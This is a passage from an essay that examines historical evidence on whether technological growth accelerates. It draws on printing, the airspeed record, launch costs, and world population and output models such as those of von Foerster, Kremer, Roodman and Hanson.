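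Our World in Data cites a larger estimate, that the cost per book fell 341-fold. The estimate is based on prices from 1483, when the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per section to set up and print 1,025 copies of Plato's dialogues, and a scribe might have charged one florin for a single copy. At those prices, printing cost the same as hiring a scribe for three copies, and the saving per copy grew with each additional one. The full saving depended on selling all 1,025 copies, and the fee for setting and printing was only part of the cost of a finished book.

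The same page reports Clark's finding that productivity in English book production, measured as a craftsman's wage divided by the price of a book, rose 20-fold in the two centuries after the press. That is hard to reconcile with his other series. If prices settled at a third of their old level, real wages would have had to rise more than sixfold, and they did not. The fall to about a third seems the safer figure for what readers paid.

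### Whether cheaper books led to more inventions

Printing could plausibly have accelerated invention, because inventors build on what other people know and cheap books make that knowledge easier to get. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print made it much easier for scholars to combine ideas from different works. Mokyr counts the press among the most important inventions for making knowledge more accessible, but he thinks its effect on the economy as a whole was small. Clark found no resulting growth in overall productivity.

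Dittmar looked for the effect in cities instead. He identified 205 European cities that acquired a press between 1450 and 1500 and compared their later population growth with that of other cities. He used population as a sign of prosperity because there are hardly any income figures for individual cities in this period. Death rates in cities exceeded birth rates, so cities grew only if they attracted migrants.

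Among cities with population figures, those with early presses grew 20 percentage points more than the others between 1500 and 1600. After adjusting for factors such as size, access to the sea, universities and political status, Dittmar found that they ended the century about 21% larger than comparable cities without a press. They had no significant growth advantage in the century before 1500.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to separate the effect of printing from the printers' choice of location. Casting type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the recipe was a trade secret. Most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz was unrelated to city growth before printing. The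 method works if distance affected later growth only through the press.

This method gives a much larger effect of about 78 percentage points for 1500–1600, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to more than 200%. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. That makes it more likely that printing helped cities grow, although the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

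Cities with early presses kept pulling ahead of comparable ones, but more slowly each century. On the simpler method, they were about 21% larger by 1600, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. A self-reinforcing process should have widened the gap faster and faster, at least until other cities caught up. Other cities acquired presses after 1500, so some of the slowdown may reflect the loss of a head start.

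The benefit was also concentrated in ports. Over the sixteenth century, the ratio of final to initial population was about four times as high in ports with an early press as in other ports, though the comparison includes only 16 ports with early presses. Away from the coast, the effect was about 11% and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes the pattern to printers selling merchants the books they needed. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught commercial calculation, and the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. The number of merchants' manuals grew very fast at first, but growth slowed to about 1% a year by the late 1500s.

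None of this measures invention. A city can attract migrants because its merchants keep better accounts, even if no one there invents anything. Some of its growth could also come at the expense of other towns. Dittmar's estimate that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth assumes that growth did not come at other towns' expense, and he offers some evidence for this. He thinks print probably played a smaller part in spreading industrial techniques, which travelled mainly with skilled workers. Printing itself is an example, since the first known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, almost a century after Gutenberg.

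Evidence on science is more direct but harder to interpret. *How the medium shapes the message*, a study in PLOS ONE, applies Dittmar's method to biographies on Wikipedia. Cities that adopted printing earlier were more likely to become the birthplace of a famous scientist or artist. Access to books may have produced more scientists, or scientists whose work reached print may have been more likely to be remembered. The study presents the result as evidence that communication technologies bias the historical record.

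Literacy is another possible link, because cheap books give people a reason to learn to read, and readers buy more books. The long-run literacy estimates that accompany the production series can't be used to test this, because they assume a link between books and readers. According to Baselight's data note on *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden calculated literacy from book consumption and prices, assuming a price elasticity of 1.4. A fall in price to one-third would then raise sales about 4.7-fold, and the method attributes any further growth in consumption to literacy.

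The number of books is also a poor measure of their content. Almost all English books of the late 1400s were on religious topics, according to research cited by Our World in Data, so useful technical knowledge did not grow tenfold when the number of books did. More recently, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* finds that average book quality has declined since authors began using AI, with the largest declines in categories where new titles multiplied fastest. Readers still gained something, because they had more reasonably good books to choose from outside the very top ranks.

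The effect of printing also depended on competition between printers, according to a research project summarised on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research. If so, the same machine could produce quite different amounts of feedback in two cities, and the size of the boost can't be inferred from the invention alone.

### Writing and printing outside Europe

People invented writing more than once, and the time from writing to printing varied greatly. Mesopotamian writing dates from before 3000 BCE, and Washington State University's *History of Books* dates the first Egyptian script to around 3000 BCE, perhaps under Mesopotamian influence. Writing arose independently in China by about 1200 BCE and in Mesoamerica by about 500 BCE. The Chinese were printing books some 1,900 years after their first known writing. Mesoamerican scribes were still writing by hand when the Spanish arrived,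 about 2,000 years after writing began there.

China also had both main printing methods long before Europe. In woodblock printing, a carver cuts the text of a whole page into a block of wood, which a printer inks and presses onto paper. *The Book Worlds of East Asia and Europe, 1450–1850* (McDermott and Burke, 2015) dates its successful use in China to about 700. Chinese printers used movable type made of ceramic by the 1040s, of wood by 1298 and of bronze by about 1490. But movable type became the main method there only for a few kinds of book in a few places.

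The usual explanation is the Chinese script. A printer needed type for thousands of different characters, with many copies of the common ones, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters and signs. McDermott and Burke put more weight on costs and organisation. Woodblock printing required simple tools and no expensive type. Carvers and printers could work separately, and families could do some of the work at home. The paper was thinner and cheaper. A publisher could also store the blocks and print more copies as demand arose, even decades later, whereas a European printer had to take the type apart to reuse it for other pages.

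European printing needed far more capital. Dittmar estimates that a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. For many Chinese publishers, movable type would have been an expensive way to produce books they could already print cheaply. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China around 1600, remarked on the huge number of books in circulation and their "ridiculously low prices". Japan tried movable type on a considerable scale from the 1590s but went back to woodblocks within about half a century.

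The absence of a Gutenberg-style jump in China doesn't mean Chinese readers lacked cheap books. No Chinese output series is as long or detailed as the European one, and woodblock printing could have gradually done much of what the press did suddenly in Europe. This makes the comparison a bigger problem for the feedback argument, because China had cheap printed text for centuries and did not industrialise first. Cheap text may have been necessary for later inventions, but it wasn't enough to produce them.

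Printing also did not spread quickly from where it was invented to the rest of Eurasia. McDermott and Burke find repeated obstacles to the transfer of printing techniques in both directions between East Asia and Europe before the mid-nineteenth century. European printers relied on paper, a Chinese invention that reached them through the Islamic world. Gutenberg also needed oil-based ink, a suitable press, skilled metalworking and customers who already bought manuscripts. Writing was only one of many requirements for printing, and the long interval between the two largely reflects how long it took for the other requirements to be present in one place.

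Woodblocks remained the main method of printing in China until the nineteenth century, yet the dates of Chinese inventions would make a convincing chart of acceleration. About 1,900 years passed between writing and woodblock printing, then 340 until ceramic type, 255 until wooden type and 190 until bronze type. Someone in China in 1500 could have wrongly predicted from these shrinking intervals that a revolution in printing was imminent.

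## Flight: sixty-six years to the Moon, and the decades since

People who argue that technology accelerates cite the 66 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to the Moon landing more than almost any other interval. Flight has much better data than book production. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) has certified aircraft speed records since 1906, so anyone can calculate how quickly the records rose and when they stopped rising.

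### The airspeed record

The Wrights estimated the airspeed of their first flight at 31 mph. The first official record, set by Alberto Santos-Dumont in 1906, was slower, at just under 26 mph. The growth rates in the table are calculated from the Speed Record Club's list of official records.

| Period | Record at the end of the period | Average gain per year | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
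|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 127 mph (Deperdussin) | 15 mph | 26% | 3 years |
| 1913–1923 | 267 mph (Curtiss R2C-1) | 14 mph | 7.6% | 9 years |
| 1923–1939 | 469 mph (Messerschmitt Me 209) | 13 mph | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 1939–1953 | 755 mph (YF-100A Super Sabre) | 20 mph | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 1953–1965 | 2,070 mph (Lockheed YF-12A) | 114 mph | 9.2% | 8 years |
| 1965–1976 | 2,193 mph (Lockheed SR-71) | 11 mph | 0.5% | 135 years |
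| 1976–2026 | 2,193 mph | 0 | 0 | none |

Until 1939 the speed record rose by 13 to 15 mph a year, which is close to linear, so its percentage growth rate kept falling. That rate was highest in the first seven years and clearly rose only once, after 1953.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* makes that rise look much larger. It treats the record as a straight line and finds that the yearly gain rose from 16 mph to 129 mph around 1956. That year the British Fairey Delta 2 beat the old record by 310 mph, which AI Impacts counts as 19 years of progress at once. Measured as a percentage, growth rose from about 7.4% a year between 1906 and 1955 to 10% a year between 1955 and 1965, and the 1956 jump was worth about four and a half years of earlier growth.

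Some of the rise also comes from flying higher. Pilots set all the records up to 1953 near the ground, but from 1955 they set them at high altitude, where thinner air causes less drag. Chuck Yeager had already reached 891 mph in the Bell X-1 rocket plane in 1947, but this did not count as an official record.

The 1976 record is 50 years old. FAI's archive entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists it as retired because of a rule change, not because anyone broke it. Several pilots flew the SR-71 faster outside official attempts, according to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*, so the true peak was a little higher. The US Air Force stopped flying the aircraft in 1998.

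### Crossing the Atlantic

Atlantic crossings provide a longer series, and their speed did grow faster over time. AI Impacts collected the fastest known crossings since Columbus, who averaged 5.8 knots on his second voyage in 1493. The record grew by 0.3% a year until 1884, when the steamship *Oregon* crossed at 18.6 knots, and then by 5% a year until 1974, when an SR-71 crossed at 1,569 knots. The largest break from the trend came in 1919 with the first non-stop flight, at 106 knots, which AI Impacts equates to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

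AI Impacts has not verified these figures, and the early ones are sparse, but a seventeenfold rise in the growth rate is too large to result from a few bad entries. Engines and then aircraft did make crossing speeds grow faster.

The record has not grown since 1974, and passengers now travel more slowly than they once could. The SR-71 flew from New York to London in 1 hour 54 minutes. In 1996 Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, made the same trip in just under three hours, a record for a commercial flight, according to Fortune (2022). The trip now takes around seven hours.

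### Why speed stopped rising

The first obstacle was drag. At ordinary speeds drag increases with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast through the same air takes four times the thrust and eight times the power. An aircraft pushes air aside with pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. As it nears that speed, the waves pile up into shock waves and drag rises steeply. Propeller tips reach this point before the rest of the aircraft, which is a large part of why the speeds of propeller aircraft levelled off first. Even with jet engines, the speed record rose only from 606 mph in 1945 to 755 mph in 1953, just below the speed of sound at ground level.

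Engineers got past this barrier by using thinner, swept-back wings and stronger engines, and by flying higher. According to Nautilus' *When passenger planes surpassed the speed of sound*, Concorde cruised at 55,000 to 60,000 feet to reduce drag, and its engines had twice the power of other large jet engines of the time.

The next obstacle was heat. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop heats up roughly in proportion to the square of the aircraft's speed. At Concorde's Mach 2.02 (2.02 times the speed of sound), it reaches about 120°C. At the SR-71's Mach 3.3, it reaches about 430°C, close to the engine temperature of nearly 427°C that FAI (2016) reports for the record flight. Ordinary aircraft aluminium weakens well below that, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium. Doubling the SR-71's speed would heat the air to well over 1,500°C, hot enough to melt steel.

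Flying faster also takes more fuel. Concorde burned several times as much per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the trade-off exists below the speed of sound too. Robson (2025), in *Why your flight could take longer in the future*, reports a University of Cambridge estimate that flying about 15% slower would save 5 to 7% of an airliner's fuel and add around 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing.

Noise also restricted supersonic routes. The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down and reach the ground as a sonic boom. People under the flight path hear it along the whole supersonic part of the route, not only where the aircraft breaks the sound barrier. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. According to Aero Corner's *How fast did Concorde fly*, a London–Singapore Concorde service stopped after three flights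 because Malaysia objected to the boom, and the US airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas below the speed of sound.

Demand for Concorde was weak because it had so few routes. Manufacturing ended in 1979 after only 16 production aircraft, according to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe*. British Airways and Air France blamed falling demand and high maintenance costs when they retired Concorde in 2003.

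Boom Supersonic, a start-up that wants to build a successor, puts more of the blame on policy. Its *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that the 1973 ban was really meant to protect American manufacturers, since a government worried about noise would have limited noise, not speed. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) instead attributes the ban to researchers' inability in 1973 to identify an acceptable level of boom. The ban surely made Concorde less profitable, but it doesn't explain the whole slowdown. It did not apply to military aircraft, whose record also stalled, and Concorde could still fly at full speed over the Atlantic, where it lost its customers anyway.

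### Supersonic and lunar flight in late 2026

No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has 130 orders and pre-orders, but it is designed to fly at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that Boom ran the core of its engine for the first time on 21 November 2026. Boom is developing the engine itself because Rolls-Royce left the project and other big manufacturers were not interested. The official target for passenger service was 2029, but founder Blake Scholl now says it may slip by "a year or two".

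In July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the sonic boom at ground level, compared with about 2 pounds per square foot for Concorde. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that commercial flights would also need a new standard for take-off and landing noise. Boom's technique for preventing the sonic boom from reaching the ground works only up to about Mach 1.3, according to Blick. So even if everything goes to plan, airline passengers in the 2030s will fly more slowly than Concorde's passengers did in 1976.

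Crewed flight to the Moon stopped for even longer, from Apollo 17 in December 1972 until Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026 and carried four astronauts around the Moon without landing. NASA (2026) plans to test landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land a crew in 2028. Outside experts doubt that date, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026), while China aims to land by 2030.

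Getting from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66 years took a burst of spending as well as technology. NASA received more than 4% of the US federal budget in the mid-1960s and now receives less than half a percent. Moon landings stopped when governments stopped paying for them, even though the technology already existed.

### Measures that kept improving

Aircraft stopped getting faster around 1970, but fares, safety and fuel use per seat kept improving. Most passengers care more about fares and safety than about speed. The table shows the number of airline passengers worldwide, from World Bank data, alongside estimates by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague of the risk of dying on a commercial flight.

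| Year | Passengers | Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 310 million | 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1980 | 640 million | 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1990 | 1.0 billion | 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 2000 | 1.7 billion | 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2010 | 2.6 billion | 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2019 | 4.5 billion | 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Passenger numbers grew by about 7.5% a year in the 1970s and about 5% a year from 1980 to 2019. They collapsed in the pandemic but had recovered by 2024. The risk of death fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every nine years. Both series are close to exponential over half a century, with no sign of acceleration.

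The measures are also connected, because once airlines stopped competing on speed, manufacturers could focus on making aircraft cheaper and safer. A plateau in one measure, such as speed, may therefore reflect a change in engineers' goals rather than a lack of ideas.

### The cost of reaching orbit

Launch costs show that a plateau can also end. They fell quickly in the first decade of spaceflight, then stayed high for decades. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) that launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit cost about $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000. The Space Shuttle cost even more, about $54,500 per kilogram, although most of it was reusable. SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut the cost to about $2,700, roughly a seventh of the 1970–2000 average.

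Reusable boosters explain only part of the fall, though they usually get the credit. Falcon 9's list price was already below $5,000 per kilogram before SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017. Reuse then let the company launch far more often, from 18 times in 2017 to more than 130 in 2024. The list price of a launch rose over those years from $62 million to about $70 million, so SpaceX seems to have kept much of the saving.

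The next large fall in launch costs is supposed to come from Starship, which SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. All 11 of its test flights up to May 2026 were suborbital, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). Costs fell in the 1960s, plateaued for about 40 years, and began falling again soon after 2005, so extrapolating the current trend would have given the wrong forecast in both the 1960s and 2005.

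### Stacked logistic curves

The usual reply to cases like the airspeed record, and one Kurzweil relies on, is that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. The successive logistic curves can then add up to sustained growth.

This works only if a successor with a higher ceiling is physically possible, is ready at about the time the old technology levels off, and does the same job at a price someone will pay. If the successor comes later, there will be a plateau in between.

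Even then, growth need not accelerate. Suppose a new technology takes over every 30 years. If each ceiling is four times the last, growth averages a constant 4.7% a year. If the ceilings are 100, 200, 300 and 400, growth falls from 2.3% a year to 1.4% and then 1.0%, even though a new technology still arrives every 30 years. Growth accelerates only if the ceilings rise by ever larger factors or new technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals.

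The change from piston engines to jets meets the basic conditions. Piston aircraft speeds were levelling off by the late 1930s, with the record growing by only 1.4% a year between 1934 and 1939. The fastest a piston aircraft has flown straight and level, 532 mph in 2017, is just 13% above the 1939 record. The first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after the last piston-engined record, and jets eventually flew 4.7 times as fast as that record. But the official record grew by 9.4% a year between 1906 and 1939 and by 4.2% a year from then until 1976, so jets kept growth going at less than half the old rate.

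Cars went through a similar change, with a much larger effect. AI Impacts (2019) finds that the land speed record rose by 1.8 mph a year before jet-propelled vehicles took over and by 164 mph a year afterwards. That rapid growth also ended, and the record has stood at 763 mph since 1997.

Rockets are the best evidence for the reply. The X-15 rocket plane reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at almost 25,000 mph in 1969. If these speeds can be compared with airspeed, the top speed of human flight grew by about 14% a year between 1939 and 1969, faster than in the piston era. A chain of three technologies did produce acceleration over those six decades.

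Top speeds then stopped rising because no fourth kind of engine followed the rocket. Artemis II came back in 2026 at about the same speed as Apollo 10, because the Earth's gravity largely determines how fast a spacecraft falls back from the Moon. Rockets never replaced jets for ordinary travel. They have to carry their own oxygen as well as fuel, and the X-15 rocket plane needed a bomber to lift it to its launch height. Rockets could go much faster than jets but could not do the same job at an acceptable price.

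Likewise, a plateau in one machine learning method would not show that AI capability had peaked, nor would a history of successful replacements show that another was coming. Heat and sonic booms, which limited aircraft, have no obvious equivalent in AI, and the maximum score on a benchmark reflects a limit of the test, not the technology. Faster aircraft did little to help engineers design the next ones, but an AI system that can write code and run experiments might help researchers develop its successor.

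## World population and output since 10,000 BCE

A larger population can speed up its own growth, because more people have more ideas and better ideas can feed more people. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and has about 8.3 billion now. On the usual estimates, population grew by roughly 0.04% a year up to 1 CE, doubling about every 1,800 years. By the late 1960s it was growing by about 2% a year, roughly fifty times the earlier rate, and doubling every 35 years. This rise in the growth rate makes population, along with output, the best historical evidence for acceleration.

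### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) asked why human numbers had not followed the curves that biologists find in other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. The researchers thought people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

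Their equation is the general growth formula given earlier, here with y for the quantity, s for the constant and B for the exponent φ:

growth rate = s × y^B.

The amount added each year is the growth rate times the size, or s × y^(1+B). If B is above zero, the solution is

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B),

where t is the year and T is the singularity date. It follows that the time left until the singularity date is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate). A population growing at 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years if B is 1, and in 100 years if B is 0.5.

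To estimate B, von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had a typical error of 7% and a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The singularity date was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and they wrote it as Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

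They did not expect an infinite population. They joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and used the result to argue for smaller families. The formula also fails when extended into the distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The table compares their formula with the United Nations' population figures, rounded.

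| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | 1.0% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion | infinite | 0.8% |

The population growth rate fell behind the formula decades before the total did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Yet in 1994, halfway to doomsday, there were still more people than the formula predicted, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, and it took decades of slower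 growth to use up that lead. Someone who checked only the total in 1994 would have thought the formula still held, 25 years after the acceleration had ended.

### How population could speed up its own growth

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model has three steps.

1. Each person has some small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
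2. Better technology gets more output from the same land. Extra workers also raise output, but each adds less than the one before because the amount of land is fixed.
3. The extra output supports more people. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, the level at which families can just replace themselves.

Output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is a number below 1. If α is one half, output per person is A ÷ √P. If output per person stays at subsistence, population rises with the square of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people. By the first step, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so the growth rate of population is too. B is then 1, as in the doomsday formula.

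The third step describes most of history fairly well. Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, says that for 95% of the time since the invention of agriculture, better technology produced more people instead of higher living standards. The first step is more doubtful. Inventors may duplicate one another's work, or find that each new idea takes more effort than the last. Either would lower B, but growth would still accelerate if B stayed above zero.

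Kremer found a natural experiment that could test his theory without fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another for roughly ten thousand years. Larger regions presumably started with more people, so under his theory they should have made faster technological progress and ended up more densely populated.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
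|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia and Europe | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The order is close to what he predicted. Only Tasmania's place is unclear, because the range of estimates for it includes the Australian figure. The people of Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and mainland Australia, died out a few thousand years after the sea isolated them.

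Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Africa, Asia and Europe had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and much of Australia is desert. The comparison is some evidence that larger populations produce more technology, but B could still be almost anything above zero.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop depends on people having more children when output rises, and they stopped doing so. Even a well-fed population can grow only so fast. Once technology improved faster than that, output per person rose above subsistence. In one country after another, richer parents then had fewer children, so further improvements in technology raised incomes without a matching rise in population.

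The rest of the loop still partly works. A richer world can afford to educate more people and employ a larger share of them in research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. AI systems that do research could in principle let growth in output expand the research workforce again, because output can pay for more machines even if it no longer leads to more births.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped accelerating, but world economic output might not have. Roodman tests this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020; also released as a preprint in May 2026), using gross world product, the value of everything produced in the world in a year. He considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than the number of people.

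His main series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in 1990 dollars. It starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times an estimated subsistence income of $400, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so the earlier figures are largely population estimates converted to dollars and add little independent evidence about that period.

Earlier researchers had usually fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an isolated error, which is unrealistic because a plague or a war lowers the level from which all later growth starts. Roodman borrowed a type of equation that economists use to model financial markets. It keeps the link between size and growth but adds a small random shock at every moment, and each shock affects everything after it. In one set of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy reaches infinity by 3000 BCE,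 while some others have not by 5000 CE.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An economy growing at 1% a year would grow at 1.46% after one doubling, 2.1% after two and 3.1% after three. Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a range equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

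Starting from the actual level of output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct. Roodman allowed for uncertainty about its parameters but not about its form.

World output has recently grown much more slowly than it would on a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, while the same doubling would have taken about 13 years on the curve. By late 2026 the curve has the economy growing at around 9% a year, but the real figure is closer to 3%. If we start from the 2000–2019 doubling and assume each later doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, the singularity date moves to about 2060, and it will keep moving later as long as growth fails to accelerate.

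Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and predicting the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, its errors would have been scattered evenly, so the nineteenth-century surge was probably more than random noise around a steady acceleration.

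He does not take 2047 as a forecast, since infinite output would violate the laws of physics. He thinks output could still rise enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or could collapse if economic activity destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He mainly concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Roodman bases this on theory as well as data. Standard growth models produce a steady rate because economists build one in, usually by assuming that technology improves at a fixed pace. When he lets technology, population and capital all depend on output, steady positive growth almost never occurs. This result seems a better reason to take acceleration seriously than the date of 2047, which recent growth has already made less likely.

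### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth accelerated in a few jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three modes, each with its own constant growth rate. The table gives the figures from the May 2000 revision, though Hanson kept revising the paper until December 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
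|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In this account, a faster-growing sector raises the overall growth rate only when it becomes a large part of the economy, which can take a long time. Farming populations grew for several thousand years while hunters still produced most of the world's output. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting quite sharply because the two competed for land and labour, whereas the transition to industry was more gradual because industry and farming helped each other.

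The three modes fit his data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The closer fit is less impressive than it seems, because the three-mode model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has only three.

Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that the growth rate will jump by about as much as it did in earlier transitions. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 9 and 16 days. In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson writes that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

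The projection depends heavily on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never come close to. Hanson thought the industrial transition was incomplete. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a 2004 restatement, he wrote that output was doubling about every 15 years and slowly approaching a doubling time of six years, or growth of about 12% a year. On Roodman's figures, the doubling time instead lengthened to 19 years.

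Part of the fast modern growth in Hanson's data comes from an adjustment for new goods. He used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong that covers one million years. DeLong (1998) multiplied output per person by an extra factor of four for the period since 1800 to allow for these goods, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Spread over two centuries, the factor adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth. If the industrial doubling time is 19 years, industry grew only about 48 times as fast as farming, and the same method gives a next doubling time of one to five months.

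Hanson's own estimate also changed a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 message to an Internet mailing list, Hanson estimated that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years.

### What jumps and a smooth curve imply for the future

If output follows a smooth hyperbola, growth should speed up with every doubling of output, so several decades without acceleration are strong evidence against that curve. If growth comes in modes, such decades are expected, and they don't help predict when the next jump will come. That jump could change growth much more abruptly than the hyperbola would, though there may be no faster modes left.

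The two accounts can therefore lead to very different probabilities of acceleration. World output has doubled about 26 times in Hanson's data, with two jumps between modes, or roughly one for every 13 doublings. If the next doubling takes 20 years and is as likely as any other to bring a jump, the chance of a new mode in that time is about 8%. On Roodman's curve, some acceleration over the same period is almost certain. Hanson's own estimate from the same history is higher than 8% because he expects each mode to last for a similar number of doublings, and the industrial mode has already had more than either of its predecessors.

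Hanson's and Roodman's projections differ less over a longer period. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that they are similar because both have the economy reaching fundamental limits within a century or so of today. He concedes that growth modes need not follow a regular pattern. His stronger claim is that either account of history undermines the assumption that growth will naturally stay constant. That is fair, but it only supports the possibility of acceleration, which is much weaker than a trend that predicts it.

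### Garfinkel's critique of the early data

All these models depend on estimates of how fast world population or output grew thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

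Other data are not much better. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six sets of population estimates and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one widely used set and wrote: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

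Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. When he fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero is well inside this range, so the data cannot rule out exponential growth. They seem to rule out Kremer's value of 1, but Garfinkel does not rely on either result because the figures are so poor.

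He prefers the idea of a single transition that lasted a few centuries. Before it, growth relied on clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and improving methods through practice. Nearly all energy came from plants, goods moved at the speed of wind or animals, and organised research hardly existed. All of that changed during the transition, so he thinks it would be surprising if one equation with stable constants described growth both before and after it.

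Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the post that the early figures are unreliable, and showed how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE would have produced a 13,000-fold rise by 1 CE. The usual estimates imply a rise of only about 40-fold, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is close enough to 40-fold for errors in the data to explain the difference. Whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500 therefore depends largely on how many people were alive in 1 CE.

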